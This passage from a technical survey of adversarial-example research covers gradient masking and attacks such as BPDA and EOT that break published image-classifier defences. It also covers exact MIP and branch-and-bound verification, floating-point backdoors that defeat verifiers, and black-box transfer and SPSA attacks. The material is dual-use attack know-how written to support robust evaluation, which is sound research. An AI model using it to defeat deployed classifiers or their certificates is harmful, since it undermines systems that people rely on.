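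| Random resizing and padding | Random changes to the picture | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Repeated use of a generative network | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | A long optimisation loop | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Nothing found | Ordinary gradient attacks | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing found | Ordinary gradient attacks | 15% |

Random resizing and padding kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried, which used a small collection of fixed resizing patterns. They considered an attack on a larger collection computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), which only needs samples from the possible patterns, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

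Reparameterisation failed against Defense-GAN, which cleans handwritten digits with an image generator. The attackers found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures every time, but the real cleaning procedure is imperfect and moves even these pictures slightly, which undid the attack. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of pictures. The remaining 55% may include robust pictures as well as ones that a better attack would break.

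Adversarial training with PGD kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, in line with its inventors' claims. It also worked better alone than with a component that masks the gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under an attack they had built for the encoding. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They attributed the loss to training against a weak attack. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds the model's real weaknesses, and a masked gradient prevents the attack from finding them.

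Nine papers from one conference can't establish how common masking is in general, but later defences failed in similar ways. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced two more defences to 0% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. One randomly replaced pixels with nearby ones, and BPDA broke it. The other cleaned pictures with a neural network that was differentiable throughout, so unmodified PGD was enough. Its designers had computed their attacks on the undefended classifier and then tested the defended one on the resulting pictures. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy with that kind of test and 0% with PGD on the whole system, at ε = 2/255.

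The designers acknowledged that their attacker was unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence and try to get round it.

### The wrong substitute gradient

BPDA can weaken an attack if the evaluator uses it where it isn't needed. This happened with Sabre, a defence that filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time.

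Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of code. Sabre's filter was differentiable, so an attacker could use its exact gradient. The evaluation code had replaced that gradient with BPDA's approximation, which treated the filter as though it did nothing.

Diallo and Patras then revised the code three times, and Carlini attacked each version:

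- The second version rounded the pixels using a function that was meant to be differentiable, but its slope was negative almost everywhere. The gradient therefore pointed away from the adversarial examples. BPDA, now in the right place, raised the attack's success to 100% on a CIFAR-10 model that Carlini had trained himself.
- The third version rounded values to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. Accuracy appeared to be 90%. When Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%.
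- The fourth version had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of PGD's steps and accuracy fell to 4%. He did not establish why.

On MNIST, the second version could also round every pixel to fully black or white. With this rounding, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, so that version had some real robustness. But Carlini points out that rounding alone had done better in an earlier study, where attacks succeeded 13% of the time.

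Diallo and Patras replied to the first critique that they had used BPDA simply to ensure that the system was differentiable, regardless of implementation details. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the paper's scope and gradient-free attacks outside its threat model. Carlini objected that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it, so a white-box threat model includes gradient-free attacks.

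The sharpest disagreement was over a reported accuracy of 92.66% at ε = 0.5, a limit that lets an attacker turn any picture uniform grey. Diallo and Patras accepted the theory but answered that "this does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". A particular attack may fail to find them, but robust accuracy depends on whether they exist, and they do at ε = 0.5.

Gradient attacks on spiking neural networks need a substitute gradient. Each neuron either sends a pulse or stays silent, so the output changes in jumps and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers train these networks with a surrogate gradient, a smooth stand-in used only on the backward pass, much as in BPDA. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that evaluators commonly attack with the same surrogate used in training, which can make the attack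 ineffective. Its own evaluation tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, developed a surrogate gradient that adapts during the attack and a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. Their attacks succeeded substantially more often across several adversarial training methods, and they conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. Adversarial training therefore does not prevent masking when the network's basic design makes the gradient unreliable.

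### A defence with several sources of masking

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, combines randomness with an unusual voting rule. It makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions, adds random noise, and takes predictions from several layers of the network. The voting rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. It then returns the third-highest score for each class, so that one very confident layer can't determine the outcome.

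The defence scored well, and when an attacker could change a blank picture without limit to make the model classify it as a cat, the result had visible cat-like features. Many robust models behave this way, and the attack could clearly follow the gradient over large distances, so it was reasonable to hope that gradient masking was not a problem.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of sharp spikes. Holding the random choices constant made the surface much smoother, so randomness was one cause. They then trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test pictures at ε = 8/255, adding one improvement to the attack at a time. AutoAttack, in the second row, is a standard package of attacks that the defenders had used.

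| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adversarial examples computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more EOT samples, adjusted steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack. The attackers still tested the resulting images on the full defence, so the drop shows that CrossMax had kept gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples. The defenders had overlooked this effect, and their own attacks were too weak to handle the defence's randomness. The cat-like features they cited as evidence of robustness don't establish it, because gradients with such features are common in robust models but can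 also occur in models that aren't robust.

While responding to the attack paper, Fort found a bug in its first version. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the perturbations were ten times larger than the defence allowed. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, in which a separate program checks the saved pictures. They don't cover the larger, adversarially trained models for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported higher robustness, because those models had not been released.

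### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification is hard to attack properly because its computation is random and very deep. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures step by step. The defence adds random noise meant to drown out the adversarial change in a picture, then uses the model to remove the noise over dozens of steps and classifies the result.

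Computing the full gradient takes a lot of memory, because an attacker has to backpropagate through every purification step and store all the intermediate results. Evaluators therefore used approximations. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, report that most papers on purification treated one of these, BPDA, as the strongest white-box attack. But BPDA usually assumes that the defence leaves pictures nearly unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, whereas diffusion models substantially alter even clean pictures.

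DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, had a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim's method lowered the figure to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% on 512 test images under ordinary PGD with the full gradient and many EOT samples. To save memory, the attack recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them all. The defence was the same in each case, but the estimate of its robustness fell with each improvement in the gradient.

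In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier attempts to compute this gradient. Rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, and some versions of the defence passed information from the original picture along paths that the attacks left out of the gradient. Earlier attacks also averaged too few random samples, whereas *DiffBreak* used up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

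They also criticise the usual test, which purifies the finished adversarial picture once and counts the attack as a failure if the model then labels it correctly. Purification is random, so the same picture may fool the model on the next attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who can submit the picture ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Using a more accurate gradient and a test that allows for repeated attempts, they found robustness below 17.19%.

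That figure is for an attacker who can keep trying, so it isn't directly comparable with the 45.83%. Kassis and colleagues argue that such an attacker is realistic for spam filters, for example, which don't block a sender after a few failures. As a better defence, they propose purifying each picture several times and taking a majority vote, which they found keeps some robustness to attacks within the usual distance limits.

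Researchers still disagree about how to attack random purification. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging the gradient over all random outcomes can mislead the attacker, because different outcomes may require different changes to the picture. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues respond that this selection weakens the attack, and that an accurately computed average gradient works better because it can steer the diffusion model itself towards producing adversarial pictures.

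## Provable attacks by exact search

An attacker who has a model's weights can search for adversarial examples without using its gradient. The attacker writes the network as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the conditions that the picture stays within ε of the original and that the model mislabels it, and uses a solver to check whether all the conditions can hold at once. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that there is no solution, it certifies that no adversarial example exists within ε of the original. The same program can therefore both attack and verify a model, and a flat or misleading gradient doesn't hinder it.

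### Writing a network as constraints

Exact search suits networks made of linear steps and piecewise-linear activation functions. The most common of these functions is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), y = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each ReLU is either off (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or on (z ≥ 0 and y = z). Once the solver fixes which units are on, the whole network is a linear function of the pixels, and linear programming can find the exact worst permitted image with that pattern. The search is difficult because N units can have up to 2^N on-off patterns.

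Tjeng and colleagues express this choice in a form that commercial solvers accept. Their verifier, MIPVerify, first calculates a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each unit's input z over the perturbation set. If u ≤ 0 the unit is always off, and if l ≥ 0 it is always on, so neither case needs a decision. For each remaining unit, which they call unstable, they add a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

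y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

When a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The other inequalities hold in each case because z lies between l and u. A problem that combines yes-or-no variables like a with ordinary ones is a mixed-integer program. An L-infinity limit adds only two linear inequalities per pixel.

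### A failure that the gradient does not reveal

Suppose a tiny model has one input x, and the margin between the true label and the only other label is

m(x) = 1 − 2 · max(0, x − 0.4)

The original input is x = 0 and ε is 1, so the attacker may choose any x from −1 to 1. At x = 0 the ReLU is off and the margin is 1. A small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves the starting point. Attacking the margin directly, which worked on the network with scaled logits, doesn't help because the margin itself is flat near x = 0.

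An exact search examines two cases:

- The ReLU is off, so x is at most 0.4. The margin is 1 throughout, and there is no adversarial example.
- The ReLU is on, so x lies between 0.4 and 1. The margin is 1.8 − 2x, which is negative for every x above 0.9 and reaches −0.2 at x = 1.

In the mixed-integer encoding, z = x − 0.4 lies between l = −1.4 and u = 0.6, and the solver minimizes 1 − 2y. The minimum is 1 when a = 0 and −0.2 when a = 1, which allows y to reach 0.6. The solver therefore returns x = 1.

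With only one input, PGD could succeed from a random start, because 30% of the range from −1 to 1 lies above 0.4. But if the model has ten inputs and the gradient is zero unless all ten exceed 0.4, the chance that a random start has a nonzero gradient is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. An exact search has to check at most 2^10 = 1,024 on/off patterns of the ReLUs, because nine ReLUs can compute the smallest of the ten inputs and a tenth can compare it with 0.4.

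The solver can also find the smallest successful change by repeating the search with different limits. In the one-input example, it finds a failure at ε = 1, proves that the model is safe at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and finds a failure again at 0.9375. Halving the interval ten times locates the boundary, 0.9, to within 0.001. This binary search gives a minimally distorted adversarial example and a proof that no other example is closer by more than the chosen precision.

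### How solvers avoid checking every pattern

Checking every pattern is infeasible for a network with thousands of ReLUs, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the worst-case complexity of MIPVerify as exponential in the number of unstable units. Practical solvers try to settle most of those units without examining both cases.

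*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that combines linear arithmetic with ReLU constraints, and tested it on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The solver extends simplex, an algorithm for linear programs. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU constraint and corrects them as it runs. It may have to split some units into their two cases to guarantee that it finishes, but often it doesn't need to.

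Branch and bound divides the problem more systematically. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this method. The solver first calculates a quick lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the picture is safe. Otherwise the solver splits a ReLU into its two cases and calculates a new bound for each.

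For example, take this margin for x between −1 and 1:

m(x) = 0.6 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5)

The margin's true minimum is 0.1, so the model is safe. To compute a lower bound quickly, the solver lets each ReLU's output lie anywhere between its true graph and the straight line joining the graph's end points. At x = 0.5 this allows the first unit to output 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the bound on the margin is −0.15, which is too low to prove the model safe. The solver then splits the first unit into two cases. For x ≤ 0, both units are off and the margin is 0.6. For x ≥ 0, the first unit's output is exactly x, and the bound rises to 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete without splitting the second unit.

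In *Fast and Complete* (2020), the process continues until the lowest bound is above zero or the solver finds an adversarial example in one of the regions. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) also runs ordinary attacks alongside the search, because a successful attack ends the search immediately. Branch and bound remains the basis of leading tools such as α,β-CROWN, according to *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

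The number of unstable units depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. The network trained with an upper bound on the worst-case loss had an average of 121 unstable units per picture, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The network trained with PGD had an average of 546, and verification took 136 seconds.

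### The smallest adversarial examples

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to measure how close a gradient attack comes to the best possible one. They had to use a very small MNIST network with three layers, about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units (24 per layer), which classified 97% of ordinary images correctly. They trained a second version with PGD, following Mądry's method.

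They chose ten test pictures and tried to change the prediction for each one to each of the nine other labels, which gave 90 cases for each combination of network and distance measure. The measures were L-infinity and L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. In each case, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which follows the gradient to look for a small successful change, supplied a first adversarial example. They then used Reluplex in a binary search for closer ones, to a precision of 0.001.

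Reluplex often ran out of time, so the table covers only the cases it finished. The last column is the average of each case's percentage gap, which can differ a lot from the percentage gap between the two average distances, especially under L1.

| Network and distance | Finished, out of 90 | Gradient attack's average distance | Smallest possible, average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
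| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the row with six finished cases, the gradient attack was on average within about 12% of the optimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues took this as support for Mądry's conjecture about first-order attacks. When the unfinished cases are included, using the closest example Reluplex found before time ran out, the average gaps under L-infinity are 6.0% and 10.6%. These are lower bounds on the true gaps, because closer examples may exist in the unfinished cases.

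In many cases the attack missed by much more than the average, and the smallest change was 30% or 40% below the one it found, even on so small a network. For a picture of the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact examples were 21% to 47% closer to the original, depending on the target label. When the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for others on the same picture. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example and towards a worse local minimum.

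Taking random steps before the attack didn't help much. When the attack began with a small step from the original picture towards the known nearest adversarial example, gradient descent reached that example. The hard part was finding this starting point, which was possible only because Reluplex had already found the example.

An attack that overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example gives a wrong verdict when ε lies between its estimate and the true distance. Suppose the closest adversarial example the attack finds for an image is at 0.211 and the closest one that exists is at 0.193, the averages for the adversarially trained network. At ε = 0.2, an evaluator who relied on the attack would wrongly count the image as safe. At ε = 0.15 or ε = 0.25, the verdict would be correct despite the gap.

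The results also support the defence. In the 35 L-infinity cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Measured by the gradient attack alone, the average rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so the attack overstated both distances but gave nearly the right improvement factor. The average gap between the attack's distance and the exact one was also similar on both networks, at 12.3% and 11.2%. If adversarial training had only hidden adversarial examples from gradient attacks, the gap would have been much wider on the trained network. The increase in distance therefore holds against every attack, known or future, within the distance measure.

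The proof covers only these 35 cases. In 7 of them, adversarial training made the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8%. The cases were also selected, because Reluplex had to finish on both networks, and they come from at most ten pictures. Carlini, Katz and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too, so a small exact test can expose bad defences. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a defence may work on tiny networks and fail on large ones.

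### How many vulnerable pictures PGD misses

MIPVerify let Tjeng and colleagues check whole test sets instead of ten pictures. It found the smallest adversarial examples two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. For several MNIST networks, it determined whether each of the 10,000 test pictures had an adversarial example within ε, so the error rates under attack for those networks are exact. The next table adds four results to the one given earlier for ε = 0.1. Its last column shows the share of pictures that PGD failed to break, among those that the network originally classified correctly and that have an adversarial example within ε.

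| MNIST network | ε | Errors before attack | Errors PGD found | Exact errors | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained with PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, trained with an upper bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, trained with an upper bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional, trained with an upper bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

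At ε = 0.4, PGD missed existing adversarial examples for almost 10% of the test set. MIPVerify found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for others too. PGD was far more likely to fail on an image when the distance to its nearest adversarial example was close to ε, which fits the gaps in distance that Reluplex had measured.

Only the first row concerns an adversarially trained network, and its reported accuracy is off by just 0.71 percentage points. The large errors are on networks trained with an upper bound on the worst-case loss, at values of ε where the networks were already inaccurate on ordinary pictures. The table is therefore weak evidence that PGD badly overestimates the robustness of PGD-trained models. It does show that PGD's result can't be treated as exact, and that the size of its error depended on the network and on ε.

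An exact search can find more errors than PGD even when it doesn't finish on every image. On another MNIST network at ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 11.51% of images. MIPVerify found errors on 14.36%, but it ran out of time on others, so the true figure could be as high as 30.81%.

### Searching for the hard cases

For some images, existing attacks find no adversarial example, but verifiers cannot prove that none exists. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents BaB-Attack, which is designed for these images. In conference slides on the work, Zhang defines a hard case as one that no verifier could prove safe and that survived both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for some of these cases, so even a thorough gradient search had missed weaknesses.

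BaB-Attack searches over the on-off patterns of a network's ReLUs instead of over images. A verifier needs a positive bound for every region, so it usually splits the region with the worst bound first, which makes the search wide but shallow. An attack needs only one adversarial example, which it finds at the bottom of the search, where every ReLU's state is fixed. BaB-Attack therefore follows a limited number of regions deep into the search, preferring those with the lowest bounds. It discards any region with a positive bound, because that region can't contain an adversarial example. A GPU computes the bounds for thousands of regions at a time.

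BaB-Attack uses ordinary attacks to guide its search. PGD produces many images that almost fool the model, and BaB-Attack records which ReLUs are on for each. It then fixes the states that many of these images share and gives the much smaller remaining problem to a mixed-integer solver. It also takes one such image, frees some of its ReLUs, and searches the neighbouring activation patterns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that this was about ten times faster than giving the whole problem to a general solver, though still slower than a gradient attack. A search that follows only some regions can end without finding an adversarial example, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

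*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) had already used a less exhaustive version of the same idea. Each on-off pattern corresponds to a region of input space in which the network is linear, and the attack optimises directly over a selection of these regions. It found smaller adversarial changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. That is in line with the average gap of about 12% on the tiny network, though this kind of attack can't show how much smaller the changes could be.

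### Attacked and certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Exact methods have become much faster since 2017. Tjeng and colleagues ran exact verification on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at ε = 8/255 and ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. But the network's designers had trained it to be easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of ordinary images. For networks trained with PGD alone, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can still be almost as wide as possible.

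*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) measured this gap on seven-layer convolutional networks, allowing the verifier up to 600 seconds per image. Each pair in the table is a network trained with PGD and one of the same design trained to be certifiable. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 contain shrunken ImageNet photographs.

| Dataset and ε | Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
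|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | PGD | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
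| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Certified | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

The certified figures come from only the first 500 test images, which is why one of them can exceed the accuracy under AutoAttack. On the full ImageNet64 test set, the certifiable networks averaged 14.1%.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, had the same difficulty with PGD-trained networks. They tested ten images for each of five combinations of dataset and ε, and α,β-CROWN verified none of them within 1,000 seconds. Zhou and colleagues, however, certified more than half the images for another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

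For the first network in De Palma's table, nearly all of the 73% of pictures that survived AutoAttack remain undecided. On the small networks where exact search could finish, the true robust accuracy was much closer to the attack's figure than to zero. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds here, but the claim that these networks are robust still rests entirely on failed attacks.

Certified training narrows the gap from the other side, by producing networks that verifiers can handle. Most current methods use interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, layer by layer, and so obtains a loose upper bound on the worst-case loss. One such method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of this bound and the ordinary PGD loss:

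L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP

A larger α makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. Both 2026 papers add distillation, in which the certifiable network also learns to imitate an adversarially trained one.

With this approach, Melis and colleagues reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. They report these as the best results for ReLU networks. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its output can change, does better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39%. At that limit, the certifiable ReLU network classified only 53.69% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 73.55% for the PGD-trained network it had imitated.

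On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certifiable training sacrifices almost no accuracy. The certifiable network of Melis and colleagues was 98.85% accurate on unaltered pictures and 93.98% certified, while the PGD-trained network scored 93.83% under AutoAttack. The certifiable network's guaranteed minimum is slightly above the most the PGD-trained network could achieve, so no future attack within ε can reverse their order. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet the ranges overlap, so it is not yet known which kind of network is more robust within ε.

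### Attacks with a guaranteed chance of success

"Provable attack" can also mean an attack with a guaranteed success rate. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, a paper presented at the ACM computer security conference CCS in 2024, developed one for an attacker who sees only the model's final label. Instead of a single altered picture, the attacker looks for a whole cloud of them: a central picture x′ plus random noise. With φ for the distribution of these pictures, f for the model, y for the true label and p for the chosen success rate, the attack must satisfy

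P over x_adv drawn from φ of [ f(x_adv) ≠ y ] ≥ p

The attacker can't calculate this probability exactly, so he estimates it by submitting many randomly noisy versions of x′ at once and counting the wrong labels. A standard statistical formula turns the count into a lower limit on the probability, which holds at a chosen confidence level. For example, if all of 100 versions fool the model, the attacker can be 99.9% confident that the probability is at least 93.3%. If all of 1,000 do, the lower limit rises to 99.3%.

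The attack has three stages. The first finds a cloud that passes the test, either by using a separate, publicly available network or by starting from a random cloud that already fools the model and reducing the change by binary search. The second moves the cloud towards the original picture while keeping the guaranteed rate above p. In the third, the attacker draws any number of pictures from the cloud and knows their minimum chance of success without further queries.

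This design targets defences that hinder ordinary black-box attacks. Some defences look for long series of nearly identical queries, and the attack's noise makes its queries less alike. Others add their own noise to disrupt the attack, but the attacker measures the success rate on the defended model, so the estimate already includes the effect of that noise. Hong and colleagues report that the attack broke both kinds of defence, as well as adversarial training.

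Their guarantee differs from a verifier's. It is statistical, applies to the model that the attacker queried, and covers the attack's success without showing that a smaller change would fail. If the attacker finds no suitable cloud, this doesn't show whether adversarial examples exist. The method also tries to make the change small instead of keeping it within a fixed ε, so its success against an adversarially trained model need not contradict that model's robust accuracy.

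### Proofs and the arithmetic of real computers

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. Most soundness proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 needs more digits than the format keeps and the added 1 is lost in rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The result also depends on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

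Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that these differences can make a certificate worthless in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They took an MNIST network that Tjeng's group had used to test MIPVerify and added a unit that computes a sum of this kind. The result reveals which arithmetic the computer is using, and in the chosen environment it activates a backdoor that changes the network's predictions. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

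Other versions reacted to the order in which the computer adds numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software and even how many images it processes at once. With the same graphics processor and software (PyTorch), one network was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the altered networks, using 100 pictures for each. A verifier that covered every way of running the network would have certified none of the pictures. All eight detected the easiest order-based backdoor, because their ordinary bounds happened to include its effect, but missed the precision-based backdoor and the hardest order-based one. That last backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, so the failure to detect it is theoretical so far. Szász and colleagues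 argue that verifiers should still catch it, because listing every order that a real system might use is very hard.

In earlier work, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the verifiers' own optimisation software. Methods that only propagate bounds don't have this weakness. Jia and Rinard (2021) attacked verification by using different precision in the verifier and the deployed network. Reluplex also uses floating-point arithmetic, so even the minimum distances that Carlini, Katz and colleagues established depend on the solver's numerical accuracy.

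These results matter most to a buyer who receives a network from someone else and trusts its certificate, because an attacker who can only alter pictures can't insert a backdoor into the weights. For an honestly trained network, rounding should matter mainly when the margin is very close to zero. It can still do harm there, and Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which changing only the order of operations produced adversarial inputs.

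An adversarial example found by exact search therefore deserves more trust than a certificate, because anyone can check it by running the picture through the deployed model. A certificate has no such simple test, and it covers only changes within its perturbation set. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if the computer always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order, with the same precision and rounding. If the order varies, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

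## Black-box attacks

Exact search needs the model's weights and becomes too slow on large networks. Black-box attacks use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on networks of any size. Evaluators can also use them to check a gradient attack. A black-box attack should never beat the best possible white-box attack, because an attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack. If a black-box attack beats the white-box attack an evaluator ran, the white-box attack was too weak.

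The three families of black-box attack differ in what the attacker must observe. A transfer attack may not require observing the target. Score-based search requires seeing the target's score for each label, usually its probability, while decision-based search requires seeing only the final label.

### Transfer from a substitute model

Networks trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, so an image that fools one may fool another. An attacker can therefore compute adversarial images on a substitute network with FGSM or PGD and submit them to the target. If the attacker already has a substitute, they do not need to query the target before the attack.

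Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker without the training data can build a substitute from the target's own answers:

1. The attacker collects a small number of pictures and asks the target to label them.
2. He trains a substitute network on those labels.
3. He alters each picture in a direction that strongly changes the substitute's output, and asks the target to label the new pictures too.
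4. After several rounds of training and querying, he computes adversarial pictures on the substitute and submits them to the target.

An attacker who starts with 100 pictures and doubles the collection five times makes 3,200 queries. The attacker can then attack any number of pictures without making more queries.

The main difficulty is that an attack can fit the substitute too closely, and later methods try to prevent this. One carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, which reduces the influence of a quirk of the substitute at a single point. Another randomly resizes and pads the picture before each gradient calculation. Hybrid attacks also use the target's responses. For example, BASES attacks several substitutes at once and adjusts their weights based on those responses.

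### Searching with scores

An attacker who sees a model's output scores can estimate the gradient without backpropagation by changing the image and measuring how the scores change. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) does this. It is an optimisation method from 1992 that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack.

Suppose a model has one input x, and the margin between the true label and the wrong one is a staircase:

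f(x) = 1 − 0.5 · floor(4x)

Here floor rounds down to a whole number. As x rises from 0 to 1, the margin falls from 1 to −1 in jumps of 0.5. The graph is flat between the jumps, so backpropagation returns a gradient of zero everywhere, including at x = 0.5, where PGD would not move. The SPSA attacker instead evaluates the function 0.25 to either side:

slope ≈ (f(0.75) − f(0.25)) / (2 · 0.25) = (−0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −2

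This is the slope of the line 1 − 2x, which the staircase follows overall. To lower the margin, the attacker must raise x. Multiplying the slope by a step size of 0.125 gives a step that moves x from 0.5 to 0.75, where the margin is −0.5 and the model outputs the wrong label.

The slope estimate depends on how far apart the two evaluations are. At x = 0.6, evaluating 0.25 to either side again gives a slope of −2, but evaluating 0.05 to either side gives zero because both points fall on the same stair.

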